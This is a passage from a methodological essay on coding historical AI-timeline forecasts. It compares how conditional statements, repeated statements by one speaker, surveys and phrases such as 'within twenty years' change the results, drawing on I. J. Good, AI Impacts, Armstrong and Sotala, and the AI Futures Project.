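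*q* × *F*(*t*) + (1 − *q*) × *G*(*t*).

A coder who *ignores the condition* uses *F* alone. This is harmless when the condition is almost certain to hold, or when it only clarifies the milestone, as with chess. Otherwise the date is usually too early, because most conditions would delay AI if they failed.

For example, imagine a speaker in 1980 who is sure that AI will arrive within 40 years if there is no major war, and thinks every year equally likely. Ignoring the condition gives a median of 2000. If she also thinks a war would delay AI by 30 years, her overall median is 2005 if she puts the chance of avoiding war at 80%, and 2015 if she puts it at 50%. If she thinks a war would end the research permanently, the median in the 50% case becomes 2020.

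*Excluding the record* avoids these calculations but penalises speakers who are careful enough to state a condition. Someone who just says "in twenty years" is also assuming that civilisation will survive, but their forecast stays in the dataset because they didn't mention it.

The third option is to *keep the condition in its own field*, with the speaker's words, the kind of condition and any probability the speaker gave. An analyst can then include or exclude conditional forecasts, or test whether they change the result. Only conditions the speaker stated belong in this field. Armstrong and Sotala warn that a search for hidden assumptions can turn a prediction into "a hundred page mess of over-detailed special cases". Conditions about the rules of a contest fit better in the milestone field, since they describe what counts as success.

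*Converting to an unconditional date* is the only treatment that makes a conditional forecast directly comparable with the others. But it needs *q*, *F* and *G*, and speakers rarely give more than a rough idea of *F*. In the war example, a coder would have to invent both the chance of war and its effects. When the condition is success itself, *G* is zero for the whole period, because AI can't arrive within 100 years if nobody builds it in that time. Good's sentence is therefore one of the few that a coder can convert without guessing what happens if the condition fails.

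### Converting Good's guess

Two assumptions are still necessary, and both are only for the sake of the example. One is that Good's "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" means one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If the condition holds, the chance of a useful artificial brain within *t* years is then

*F*(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/20) / ln 1.5),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The median is 20 years, or 1979. Strictly, the distribution should stop at 100 years, but only about 4 parts in 100,000 of it lie beyond that, so the cut makes almost no difference here.

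The other assumption is a number for "odds on", which covers any probability above 50%. If Good meant 60%, his overall median is the time at which 0.6 × *F*(*t*) = 0.5, so *F*(*t*) = 0.833. That point is 0.967 standard deviations above the median of *F*. Multiplying 20 by 1.5 to the power 0.967 gives 29.6 years, or about 1989.

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The last column treats the factor of 1.5 as a 95% range instead, which makes the standard deviation about half as large.

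| Meaning of "odds on" | Median if 1.5 is one standard deviation | Median if 1.5 is a 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1980 | 1980 |
| 75% | 1983 | 1981 |
| 60% | 1989 | 1983 |
| 55% | 1993 | 1985 |
| 51% | 2005 | 1990 |

If Good thought success very likely, ignoring the condition changes the date by a year or so. If he thought the odds were close to even, the date depends heavily on the exact probability, which he never gave. Lowering it from 60% to 51% adds 16 years to the date in the middle column, and "odds on" could mean either. At exactly 50%, the median would be the end of the century he allowed, and below 50% there would be no median within that century.

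Good followed "odds on" with arguments on both sides, which suggests that he was not close to certain. His arguments against success were the huge number of neurons in the human cortex and the possibility that making life by chemical means would be easier than building an artificial brain. His arguments in favour were that he expected electronic units perhaps a million times as fast within ten years, and that he thought people could select designs more intelligently than evolution had. A probability of about 60% or 75% fits that discussion better than 90%.

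His 1965 statement gives a rough lower limit for "odds on". He then thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not by the end of the twentieth century, 41 years after the 1959 guess. If the range in that guess is read as one standard deviation, *F*(41) is about 0.96, so the overall chance by 2000 passes one half only if "odds on" meant at least 52%. This assumes that his opinion had not changed. He had also raised the standard for the machine by 1965, which would make the required figure higher.

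For the main column, 1979 is still the better entry, provided the record labels it as conditional and keeps "odds on" in the probability field. Good gave the lecture in December 1958, so a coder who counts from the talk instead of the printed version should enter 1978. In AI Impacts' format, the strict minPY is 2059, or 2058 if counted from the talk, because the end of the 100 years is the only date to which Good gave better than even odds.

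## Several statements by one person, and surveys

Between 1959 and 1970, I. J. Good made four statements about when a thinking machine would arrive. In 1959 he said it was 20 years away, in 1962 he named 1978, in 1965 he wrote "within the twentieth century", and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. If each statement gets its own row, an average over the rows counts Good four times. Whether that is appropriate depends on how many separate forecasts he made, since some of the statements may repeat an earlier one or concern a different machine.

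### How many forecasts did Good make?

The first two look like one forecast. The 1959 guess points to 1978, the year he named in 1962, if it is counted from the December 1958 lecture instead of the printed version. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) also cites the earlier paper when he describes the "explosive development in science" that such machines would start. He reuses the phrase "odds on" for his belief that machine intelligence has no ceiling.

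The two forecasts word the milestone differently. In 1959 Good forecast a "really useful" artificial brain, and in 1962 he forecast "all this". By "all this" he probably meant the machine and the burst of science that would follow it. Just before that phrase, he imagines an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and joining into one, as a possible route to world government, but he can hardly have meant to date that to 1978. In 1959 he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful "until it is somewhere near to the critical size", and that only a "very short transition period" would separate having no very good machines from having a great many. On that view, the same date can serve for both milestones.

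Good's estimate of the cost of a machine that could design a better one rose from "say" $100 million in 1959 to a central figure of about five times that in 1962. He seems to have thought about the problem again and arrived at the same year. This is some evidence of how firmly he held the date, but the 1962 date isn't a second independent opinion.

The third statement comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which was published in 1965 but grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. A coder who enters 1965 therefore dates the opinion at least several months, and perhaps more than two years, too late.

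Another passage in the paper counts against reading "within the twentieth century" as a vaguer way of saying 1978, though it could be one, because anyone who expects a machine in 1978 also thinks it more probable than not by 2000. Good thought that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together, and that the feats they performed "by say 1980" were likely to encourage large grants for further development. Someone who expects to be raising money for that development in 1980 no longer expects the machine in 1978. The passage also makes 1982, the midpoint rule's year for this statement, look rather early.

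Good seems to have changed his mind about the date. The higher standard he set in 1965 probably doesn't explain the delay, because he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

In 1970 Good repeated the argument, which his paper's abstract describes as "previously published", but gave a more exact date of 1994, with a margin of ten years. If that margin is one standard deviation of a bell curve, he gave the machine about a three-in-four chance of arriving by the end of 2000, which agrees with his earlier phrase "more probable than not".

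Good's four statements probably contain two forecasts. When he spoke in 1958 and wrote in 1962, he expected the machine in about 1978. From about 1963, he expected it some time after 1980.

If the search had also found printed versions of Good's talks containing the same forecast, those rows would have been duplicates, meaning one statement found in several places. AI Impacts deleted duplicates, and few people would object. Restatements are harder to handle because the speaker did repeat the forecast at a later date. Good repeated a year, so his lead time shrank from 20 years to 16. John McCarthy repeated an interval, "five to 500 years", so his predicted dates moved later each time. Good therefore looks more optimistic in 1962 than in 1959 on a chart of lead times, and McCarthy appears to keep postponing AI on a chart of dates, though neither had necessarily changed his mind.

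### Rules for repeated statements

Other people besides Good appear more than once in the original data. Ray Kurzweil has several rows, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber seem to have at least two each. Hans Moravec made two of the three forecasts dated between 1971 and 1992, so keeping one row per person would leave only two records for that period.

The table applies five rules to Good. It uses 1979 for the 1959 statement and the midpoint rule's 1982 for the 1965 one.

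| Rule | Good's dates | Average | Good's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 1979, 1978, 1982, 1994 | 1983 | 4 |
| Keep the first | 1979 | 1979 | 1 |
| Keep the last | 1994 | 1994 | 1 |
| Drop repeats within ten years | 1979, 1994 | 1986 | 2 |
| Weight each speaker equally | all four, a quarter each | 1983 | 1 |

*Keeping everything* suits a study of how opinion changed, provided the analyst compares each speaker's statements with his own earlier ones. Good, for example, moved his predicted date 15 years later over a span of 11 years. A comparison across the whole dataset can't detect such changes. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a statement and the lead time, but Grace and Christiano had already deleted most repeat statements by the same person, so the figure mainly reflects differences between people.

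An analyst who wants to know what the typical speaker thought should count each speaker once. Keeping each speaker's first statement records what people believed before their own forecasts had time to fail. Keeping the last gives their most considered view, but it is a bad basis for judging accuracy because it removes forecasts the speaker later abandoned. For example, someone who said "next year" every year until AI arrived would be scored only on the final, correct forecast.

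*Equal weighting* uses all the statements without giving more weight to people who made more of them, but a speaker's average may be a date the speaker never believed in. Good's average of 1983, for example, falls between his two opinions.

*Dropping repeats within ten years*, the AI Impacts rule, is a compromise that allows for people changing their minds over a career. It happens to work very well for Good, since it keeps one statement of each of his two forecasts. However, the wording is somewhat unclear about which earlier statement to measure from. Good's 1970 statement came eleven years after his 1959 statement but only five after his 1965 one, so a coder will keep it if measuring from the last row kept but delete it if measuring from his previous statement.

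### Counting independent opinions

The remaining option is to keep every row and *model speakers as groups*. The analyst treats each lead time as the sum of an overall average, the speaker's usual difference from that average, and an amount particular to the statement. The correlation *r* between statements by the same speaker is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between speakers. It is 1 if each speaker always gives the same lead time, and 0 if a speaker's statements are no more alike than statements by different people.

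With *n* statements in all and *m* from each speaker, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

The effective sample size is the number of independent statements that would estimate the average equally precisely. For example, if 20 speakers make three statements each, and the correlation *r* between statements by the same speaker is 0.8, the 60 statements are equivalent to 60 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 23, independent ones. The 40 repeat statements therefore add about as much information as three new speakers making one statement each.

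A group model also gives a speaker who made *m* statements a weight between one and *m*. With *r* = 0.8, Good's four statements would count 1.18 times as much as a single statement by another speaker, and with *r* = 0.2 they would count 2.5 times as much. The model suits questions about the typical speaker when the data include enough repeat speakers to estimate *r*. With only a few, the estimate is unreliable. The simple version of the model also assumes that two statements made a year apart are no more alike than two made twenty years apart.

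Kaj Sotala's test of whether people expect AI within their own lifetimes shows how much repeats can matter in practice. He found that 31 of 65 predicted dates fell within the speaker's assumed lifetime, or 48%. Some people had made several predictions, so he repeated the count with only the earliest from each. This left 46, of which 19 fell within the speaker's lifetime, or 41%. (He gives the first total as both 65 and 66, but his counts of 31 inside and 34 outside add up to 65.)

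By subtraction, 12 of the 19 later statements he set aside, or 63%, predicted AI within the speaker's lifetime. Ageing alone should lower this share, because a speaker who keeps giving the same lead time has fewer years left on each occasion. The more likely explanation is that people who expect to see AI themselves talk about it more often. But 19 statements by a handful of people are weak evidence, and neither 48% nor 41% suggests that forecasters nearly always predict AI within their own lifetimes.

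A narrower version of the folklore is that people predict AI will arrive *just* before their own deaths. Sotala tested this version only on data without repeats, so that a few people would not have undue influence. In 6 of the 37 cases he used, the predicted date was within five years of the speaker's expected death, before or after. The number of cases fell from 46 to 37, presumably because this test needs the speaker's age, while the yes-or-no count could include some very distant dates without it.

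Deleting a speaker's repeat statements can give a more reliable average than keeping them, as an example based on Sotala's 65 statements shows. Suppose that 41 of his 46 speakers made one statement each, four made five each and one made four. When the numbers are unequal, *m* in the formula is the sum of the squares of each speaker's number of statements, divided by *n*. Here that is 157 / 65, or about 2.4. With *r* = 0.8, the effective sample size of all 65 statements is about 30. Keeping one statement per speaker gives 46, so a plain average of those 46 is more reliable than a plain average of all 65. With these numbers, deletion is better whenever *r* is above about 0.3.

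### Two forecasters reconstruct their own views

Few people keep a full record of their forecasts, and even forecasters can find it hard to date their own old opinions. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. After several newspapers misreported how the group's views had changed, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo traced their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) back to 2018. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives 15 dated medians for Kokotajlo and nine for Lifland. The table shows some of Kokotajlo's.

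| When | Evidence | Median entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | about 50% chance of the "point of no return" by 2030 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | his later recollection | 2029 |
| November 2023 | median date for being able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
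| April 2025 | median for the "intelligence explosion" | 2028 |
| January 2026 | median for AGI | December 2030 |

All 15 statements were made within ten years of each other, so AI Impacts' rule would keep only one of them, and the data would no longer show the largest change of mind in the series. Keeping the first statement gives a forecast of 2070, while keeping the last gives 2030.

Part of that change may come from the coding. The median falls by 20 years between early 2020 and November 2020, but the first figure is the post's guess ("maybe something like 2050") from a 40% probability, and the second is a probability he stated for a different milestone. If a coder instead assumes that AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, 40% by 2040 implies a median of 2047, and the 30% from 2018 implies about 2061 instead of 2070. A strict coder would record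 no median for the 2018 or early 2020 statement, only a "maximum improbable year" of 2040 in AI Impacts' format.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also needed a rule for forecasts that gave only a year. Their graph places a prediction of "2030" at 2030.5, halfway through the year, because they have no record of when in the year it fell. This is sensible, since 2030.0 would be half a year too early on average. But the rule can mislead when a forecaster becomes more precise. Lifland's median was "2035" in November 2025 and "Jan 2035" two months later, which the graph places at 2035.5 and about 2035.0. His AGI forecast therefore appears to move six months earlier, though he may not have changed his mind.

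Several entries rest on memory. One remark by Kokotajlo, written around December 2022, is the evidence for his median both then and in August 2021. The post quotes him as having joined OpenAI in early 2022, but the next entry says he joined late that year. If the people involved can't agree on a date four years later, an outsider coding a forecast from the 1960s should expect errors of the same size.

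They handled missing evidence well. From 2013 to 2017 Kokotajlo thought AGI within his lifetime was plausible, but they entered "Unknown" for those years because they found no numbers. In 2020 Lifland gave a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI". They left his AGI median for that year blank too, because he was not sure what it had been, though it was "probably later". Armstrong's rule of taking the date as it stands would have made 2041 his AGI forecast.

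The newspapers made the kinds of mistakes that coders also make. According to AI Futures Project, some articles compared an old mode with a new median. Others treated the default output of the group's model as Kokotajlo's opinion, although it used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Counting from 2027 adds another year that does not reflect any change in his view.

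### Surveys as single rows

Although one person, Good, has four rows, the original dataset gave a whole survey only one, in which Armstrong entered the median expert's prediction. Grace and Christiano later removed the large surveys.

The artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected the machine within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) Recording only the reported median of 50 years turns the survey into a single forecast of 2022 and leaves out that about 18 respondents expected the machine by 1992 and about 28 expected it after 2022. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so the spread of their answers is the survey's only sign of uncertainty.

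The choice matters most for the early period, when there are few other predictions. AI Impacts has only six from before 1980, and Michie's survey had eleven times as many respondents. All six predictions have lead times below the dataset's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. This is AI Impacts' main evidence that early forecasters were unusually optimistic.

| Treatment of the survey | Early records | Lead time under 30 years |
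|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6 | 100% |
| One row, at the median | 7 | 86% |
| One row per respondent | 73 | 33% to 62% |

The last figure is a range because the 32% who answered between 20 and 50 years could be on either side of 30. Even at the top of that range, early experts as a group look much less optimistic than those who volunteered a date in public. The 1.6% also assumes that the six statements are independent. Two of them are Good's, which the ten-year rule allows, and if those two were certain to fall on the same side of 30 years, the chance would double to about 3%.

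If each respondent gets a row, the survey's 67 answers will outnumber all 65 records in AI Impacts' dataset, even though they all came from one question, asked once, with the same few options. The effective sample size formula applies here too, with the survey in place of the speaker. If answers to the same survey have a correlation of 0.05, the 67 count as 67 / (1 + 66 × 0.05), or about 16 independent forecasts. The correlation is invented, but the example shows that one row is too few and 67 are probably too many.

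Surveys are best recorded on a separate sheet, with the question, the options and the full distribution of answers. An analyst who studies public statements can then leave them out, and one who wants to know what experts believed in 1972 can start with that year's survey. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the subject until 2005.

Alexander Kruel's interviews, which supplied about a third of AI Impacts' records, resemble both individual statements and a survey. As in a survey, Kruel chose whom to approach and asked everyone roughly the same questions within a short period. But the answers were published under the interviewees' names, and the interviewees were a mixed group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Muehlhauser finds it "tempting" to treat the series as a survey. AI Impacts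 places it "somewhere between statements and surveys" and includes it in both sets of data.

That double entry weakens AI Impacts' comparison of surveys with public statements. It found that the AI researchers in Kruel's series gave a median of 2062, 11 years later than AI researchers in the public statements, while his AGI researchers gave 2031, two years earlier than AGI researchers in the public statements. But the public statements include Kruel's interviews, so the comparison is partly between his interviewees and themselves, which should make both differences smaller. The other five surveys in the comparison don't have this problem to the same degree. The dates from two of them were 7 and 23 years later than those in similar public statements, and the dates from the other three fell within the range of such statements.

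Each interviewee can keep a row in the main dataset if another field names the interview series. An analyst can then group the rows by series, just as a field for the speaker's name lets them group Good's four statements. They can also remove Kruel's interviews from the public statements before comparing those statements with a survey.

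## How the coding rules change the distribution

AI Impacts made the only direct comparison of coding rules on real data. It calculated the mean and median predicted year using four sets of years: Armstrong's originals, his years after Grace and Christiano edited the list, and Grace and Christiano's own two limits, minPY and maxIY. minPY is the year from which AI is predicted to be more likely than not, and maxIY is the year until which it is predicted to be less likely than not.

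| Coding | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's year, original list | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong's year, edited list | 2046 | 2030 |
| minPY | 2067 | 2037 |
| maxIY | 2067 | 2033 |

Cutting the list from 95 records to 65 raised the mean by six years and left the median unchanged. Replacing Armstrong's year with minPY raised the mean by another 21 years and the median by seven. The two columns cover slightly different sets of people because some speakers have no minPY.

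Grace put the median of the individual predictions "somewhere in the 2030s, depending on how you count". The median minPY for statements made since 2000 is 2042, so leaving out the older statements moves the median five years later, nearly as large a change as replacing Armstrong's rule makes.

### Why means move and medians barely do

The list contains a 2012 prediction of AI in the year 3012. Grace left it off her chart, presumably because it would have squeezed every other point into one corner. Deleting it from a column of 65 dates with a mean of 2067 would lower the mean to 2052. The median would shift by half a place in the order of dates, probably a year or two at most. If the speaker had said 2112 instead, the median would be the same and the mean would fall by almost 14 years.

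A 21-year rise in the mean of 65 rows requires a total rise of 1,365 years, and a few distant forecasts can account for most of that. For example, if the 2012 speaker said "within 1,000 years", the midpoint rule gives 2512 and minPY gives 3012, a difference of 500 years. John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" would add another 248 years, since the midpoint rule gives 2229 and minPY gives 2477. Together, these two rows would account for more than half of the total.

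The original list had the same weakness. Armstrong and Sotala count seven predictions beyond 2100 among their 95. One of them is Armstrong's own forecast of 2207, which alone raises the original mean by nearly two years.

AI Impacts calls its means "fairly meaningless" for this reason. The median is a better summary because outliers barely affect it, but it still shifts if a new rule moves many of the dates near the middle of the list. Here it rose by only seven years, probably because many statements give a definite year, which is coded the same way under every rule.

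### Nine quotations under different rules

The best-known early forecasts are vaguer, so the choice of rule matters more for them. The table gives lead times for nine statements by four people, first under the deadline rule and then under the midpoint rule. These lead times were calculated from the quotations as an illustration and are not in either dataset. The nine statements are famous and hard to code, so they are not a representative sample of early opinion.

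The last column dates each forecast according to its wording. It uses Good's central date where he gave one, the end of the period for a stated number of years or a generation, and the midpoint for a century, a lifetime or a narrow range. For McCarthy's very wide range, it uses the geometric mean of the endpoints. A generation is 30 years throughout, and a lifetime ends at age 80.

| Statement | Time phrase | Deadline | Midpoint | By wording |
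|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 30 | 21 | 20 |
| Simon, 1960 | within twenty years | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Minsky, 1961 | within our lifetime | 46 | 23 | 23 |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Good, 1965 | within the twentieth century | 35 | 17 | 17 |
| Minsky, 1967 | within a generation | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | three to eight years | 8 | 5 | 5 |
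| Good, 1970 | 1994 ± 10 | 34 | 24 | 24 |
| McCarthy, 1977 | five to 500 years | 500 | 252 | 50 |
| Median | | 30 | 17 | 20 |
| Mean | | 80 | 43 | 23 |
| Lead times of 16 to 25 years | | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Changing from the deadline rule to the midpoint rule cuts the median lead time from 30 years to 17. Using the median doesn't prevent this shift, because lead times shorten for every statement except Good's 1978 forecast, eight of the nine. The mean falls by 37 years, 28 of which come from McCarthy's statement alone.

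A historian could therefore cite the same nine sentences to show that the pioneers typically expected AI in 30 years, or in 17. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the deadline rule ignores Good's central dates, and the midpoint rule implies that Simon expected a machine that could do any human work by 1970. The median of 20 years in the last column is easier to defend, although it depends on more judgements.

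Rules about repeated and doubtful statements also change the results. Four of the nine rows come from Good and three from Minsky. One of Minsky's is the *Life* magazine quotation that he denied. Muehlhauser documents that the article was careless, noting for example that it calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

| Statements kept | Rows | Median, deadline | Median, midpoint | 16 to 25 years, deadline | 16 to 25 years, midpoint |
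|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 30 | 17 | 2 | 5 |
| All but the disputed 1970 quotation | 8 | 32 | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Impacts' ten-year rule | 5 | 34 | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| Earliest from each speaker | 4 | 38 | 22 | 1 | 2 |

Removing repeats lengthens the median under both the deadline and midpoint rules, mainly because it removes several of the shorter forecasts by Good and Minsky. How a coder treats repeats changes either median by at most eight years, while the two medians differ by 11 to 16 years whichever statements the coder keeps. For these quotations, then, how the coder reads the time phrases matters more than how they treat repeats.

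Listing Brad Darrach as the speaker of the 1970 quotation, as the original dataset does, adds a fifth speaker and lowers the deadline median for the earliest statements from 38 years to 30.

### The cluster at 16 to 25 years

The best-known finding from the original data is that people tend to put AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) put it 16 to 25 years away. They considered this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, and were more troubled that the non-experts' lead times looked almost identical to the experts'.

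That comparison turned out to rest on a misread column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the public dataset doesn't say who is an expert. It has a column for how each speaker arrived at the prediction, and exactly 62 rows are labeled "expert authority" there. The label seems to cover both experts who relied on their own intuition and other people who relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, while Darrach counted as an expert.

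Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appear in both groups. According to Grace, these duplicates make up a little over 10% of the data, so they explain only part of the similarity. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was an error. The error doesn't change the combined count of 34 out of 95 predictions (36%), but that count does depend on how phrases such as "within thirty years" are read.

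The deadline rule puts a forecast of AI "within *h* years" in the cluster of 16 to 25 year lead times when *h* is between 16 and 25. The midpoint rule, which halves *h* and rounds down, does so when *h* is between 32 and 51. These ranges don't overlap, so no "within" forecast counts towards the cluster under both rules.

| Phrase | Deadline rule | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|
| "in about twenty years" | 20, inside | 20, inside |
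| "within twenty years" | 20, inside | 10, outside |
| "within a generation" of 25 years | 25, inside | 12, outside |
| "within thirty years" | 30, outside | 15, outside |
| "within forty years" | 40, outside | 20, inside |
| "within fifty years" | 50, outside | 25, inside |
| "ten to thirty years" | 30, outside | 20, inside |
| "in my lifetime", said at age 40 | 40, outside | 20, inside |
| "in my lifetime", said at age 60 | 20, inside | 10, outside |

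Forecasts phrased in terms of a century or a lifetime are especially likely to create a cluster under the midpoint rule. "Within the twentieth century" gets a lead time of 16 to 25 years if it was said between 1949 and 1968, a period that covers most of AI's first two decades. "In my lifetime" gets the same lead time if the speaker was between 29 and 48, the ages at which many researchers do much of their work. Under the deadline rule, the same lead times come from statements made between 1975 and 1984, or by speakers aged 55 to 64.

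The midpoint rule codes "within thirty years" as 15 years, one year below the 16-to-25-year band that Armstrong and Sotala use in their counts. Their abstract, however, describes the cluster as 15 to 25 years. Including 15 would raise the midpoint count from five to six of the nine quotations. A band of 16 to 25 is reasonable, but the result's dependence on one year at the edge should be noted.

The midpoint rule strengthens the cluster in the nine quotations, but it could weaken the cluster in a list where "within twenty years" is more common than "within forty" or "within fifty". Armstrong's published criteria don't give the number of such phrases or his reading of each one. The size and direction of the effect on the real cluster are therefore unknown, and only a count in the spreadsheet could establish them. A net loss of ten rows would reduce the share from 36% to 25%, and a net gain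 of ten would raise it to 46%.

Armstrong later supplied a partial test, which Grace published with her correction. He recounted lead times using the edited dataset's minPY, which always treats "within" as a deadline. He found that 36% of predictions were between 10 and 25 years ahead and 22% were more than 75 years ahead.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
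| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The new total of 36% covers a band about 15 years wide, while the original 36% covered ten years, so the match is a coincidence and the predictions are about a third less concentrated than before. Removing duplicates may have caused some of that change, and the new coding some of the rest.

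A band can also hold many predictions simply because nearer dates are more popular than distant ones. Suppose the number of predictions fell exponentially with lead time, with half below the edited dataset's median of 30 years. The share beyond *t* years would be 2^(−*t*/30), and about 23% would fall between 10 and 25 years. The actual share is 36%, so the cluster seems to remain under a rule that reads "within" as a deadline, and it can't be just a product of midpoints.

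Armstrong saw a clear tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group but "others". That seems too strong for AI researchers, whose 27% is close to what a steady decline would produce. The percentages in the table fit group sizes of 13, 22, 15 and 8, which would make the 27% six people. Of the 21 speakers in that range, 14 would then be futurists or people working specifically on AGI. If the search had found more ordinary AI researchers and fewer from those two groups, the cluster would probably have been smaller under any coding rule.

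### Early and late predictions

AI Impacts also compared lead times before and after 2000 and found them similar. For each number of years ahead, it calculated the share of early and late speakers who predicted AI within that time. The largest gap between the two groups was about 15 percentage points, which is fairly likely to arise by chance in a dataset this small. The correlation between date and lead time was also weak, at 0.13. However, most of the predictions came within twenty years of one another, so a change would be hard to detect.

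The median minPY is 2024 for the early statements and 2042 for the late ones. Most or all of that 18-year difference could be because the late statements were made later, so predicted dates alone don't establish a change.

Much of even this weak correlation may come from the forecast of 3012. Consider a hypothetical set of 57 other statements whose dates average 2000, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Their lead times average 40 years, with a standard deviation of 40, and are uncorrelated with the date. Adding one forecast made in 2012 with a lead time of 1,000 years produces a correlation of about 0.10. These hypothetical figures are plausible for this dataset. Using the rank order of the lead times would avoid the problem.

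The six statements from before 1980 are the exception to the general similarity. All six fall below the 30-year median, which would happen by chance one time in 64 (1.6%). AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* contrasts them with the 1972 survey, whose 50-year median is the third longest of the eleven surveys it compares. AI Impacts considers the survey substantial evidence against the idea that people were unusually optimistic at the time.

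With only six rows, decisions about what to include have a large effect. Turing's 1950 forecast for about 2000 has a lead time of 50 years, so it can't be one of the six. A coder who accepts his five-minute game as a stand-in for human-level AI, as Armstrong's rule about milestones would allow, has seven early rows, six of them below the median. The chance of at least six out of seven falling below the median is about 6%. Adding McCarthy's 1977 range, which has a minPY lead time of 500 years, raises the chance to 14%. If the coder also overlooks the "may" in Minsky's 1961 lifetime remark and includes it, the chance rises to 25%.

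It would be a mistake to restore only the forecasts with long lead times. Good's 1962 guess of 1978, which the ten-year rule excludes, would shift the result in the opposite direction. But three defensible additions can change the result from 1.6% to 25%, so it is not strong evidence about a whole generation of researchers.

How coders read time phrases could also change the distribution. Of the nine quotations, three have lead times below 30 years under the deadline rule, and eight do under the midpoint rule. A fair comparison would apply the midpoint rule to the later statements as well, which might also lower the overall median, though by less if later speakers more often named a year. In the extreme case, every early speaker says "within thirty years" and every late one says "in about thirty years". The deadline rule then gives both groups a lead time of 30 years, while the midpoint rule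 gives the early speakers 15 and makes them look twice as optimistic.

Sorting speakers into groups may hide a real change. The AI Impacts data include no AGI researchers from before 2000 but 13 from later, and this group is generally more optimistic than other AI researchers.

| Median minPY | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers | Futurists | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | none | 1988 | 2031 | 2036 | 2024 |
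| 2000 onwards | 2033 | 2051 | 2030 | 2101 | 2042 |

If a typical early statement by an AI researcher dates from about 1965 and a typical late one from about 2010, the group's medians imply lead times of roughly 23 and 41 years. AI researchers may well have become more cautious while optimistic AGI researchers joined the collection and kept the overall figures level. However, there are only seven early AI researchers, and AI Impacts warns that the early medians are noisy. It also thinks these researchers predicted early dates at least partly because they spoke so long ago. Coding AI and AGI researchers as one category would hide the possible change.

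Armstrong and Sotala examined the same question using 15 predictions that had already failed. The lead times of these predictions resembled those of the whole list, so they inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts objects that predictions with short lead times fail sooner, so the failed ones are not a fair sample of old opinion.

Suppose that people made predictions in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and that each time a third of them predicted AI in ten years, a third in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, all the dates predicted in 1980 have passed, along with two-thirds of those predicted in 1990 and one-third of those predicted in 2000. Half of the failed predictions then have a lead time of ten years and only a sixth have one of thirty, although opinion never changed. If the failed predictions in a real list have the same mix of lead times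 as the whole list, the newer predictions probably contain fewer long lead times than the older ones.

The coding rule also determines which predictions have failed by a given date. At the end of 1990, someone checking the nine quotations would have counted four failures under the deadline rule and seven under the midpoint rule. Under the deadline rule, the four failures have a median lead time of 18 years, compared with 30 for all nine predictions, because the longer forecasts had not yet reached their deadlines.

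## Recording and checking the coder's judgements

Poor documentation can lead to errors like the misreading of the "expert authority" column, which spoiled the 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that they had noted each prediction as "expert" or "non-expert", but Grace could find only the "expert authority" label, which described how a speaker had reached a prediction. She matched it to the paper's two groups by counting the rows with and without it.

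Sotala explained on his website that he had coded the data one way but, after "a communication error", the analysis treated it as something else. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that they had published the data, which allowed Grace to catch it. He added that the paper's general doubts about expert forecasts had other support, such as how widely the experts disagreed.

The mistake was hard to see because most names were labelled as a reader would expect. Grace noticed only about ten obviously doubtful entries. For example, Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AI, lacked the label, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom had it. Grace had to infer the label's meaning from comments and context. The 2012 paper lists expert authority as one way of reaching a prediction, but this does little to explain the column heading to an analyst using the spreadsheet.

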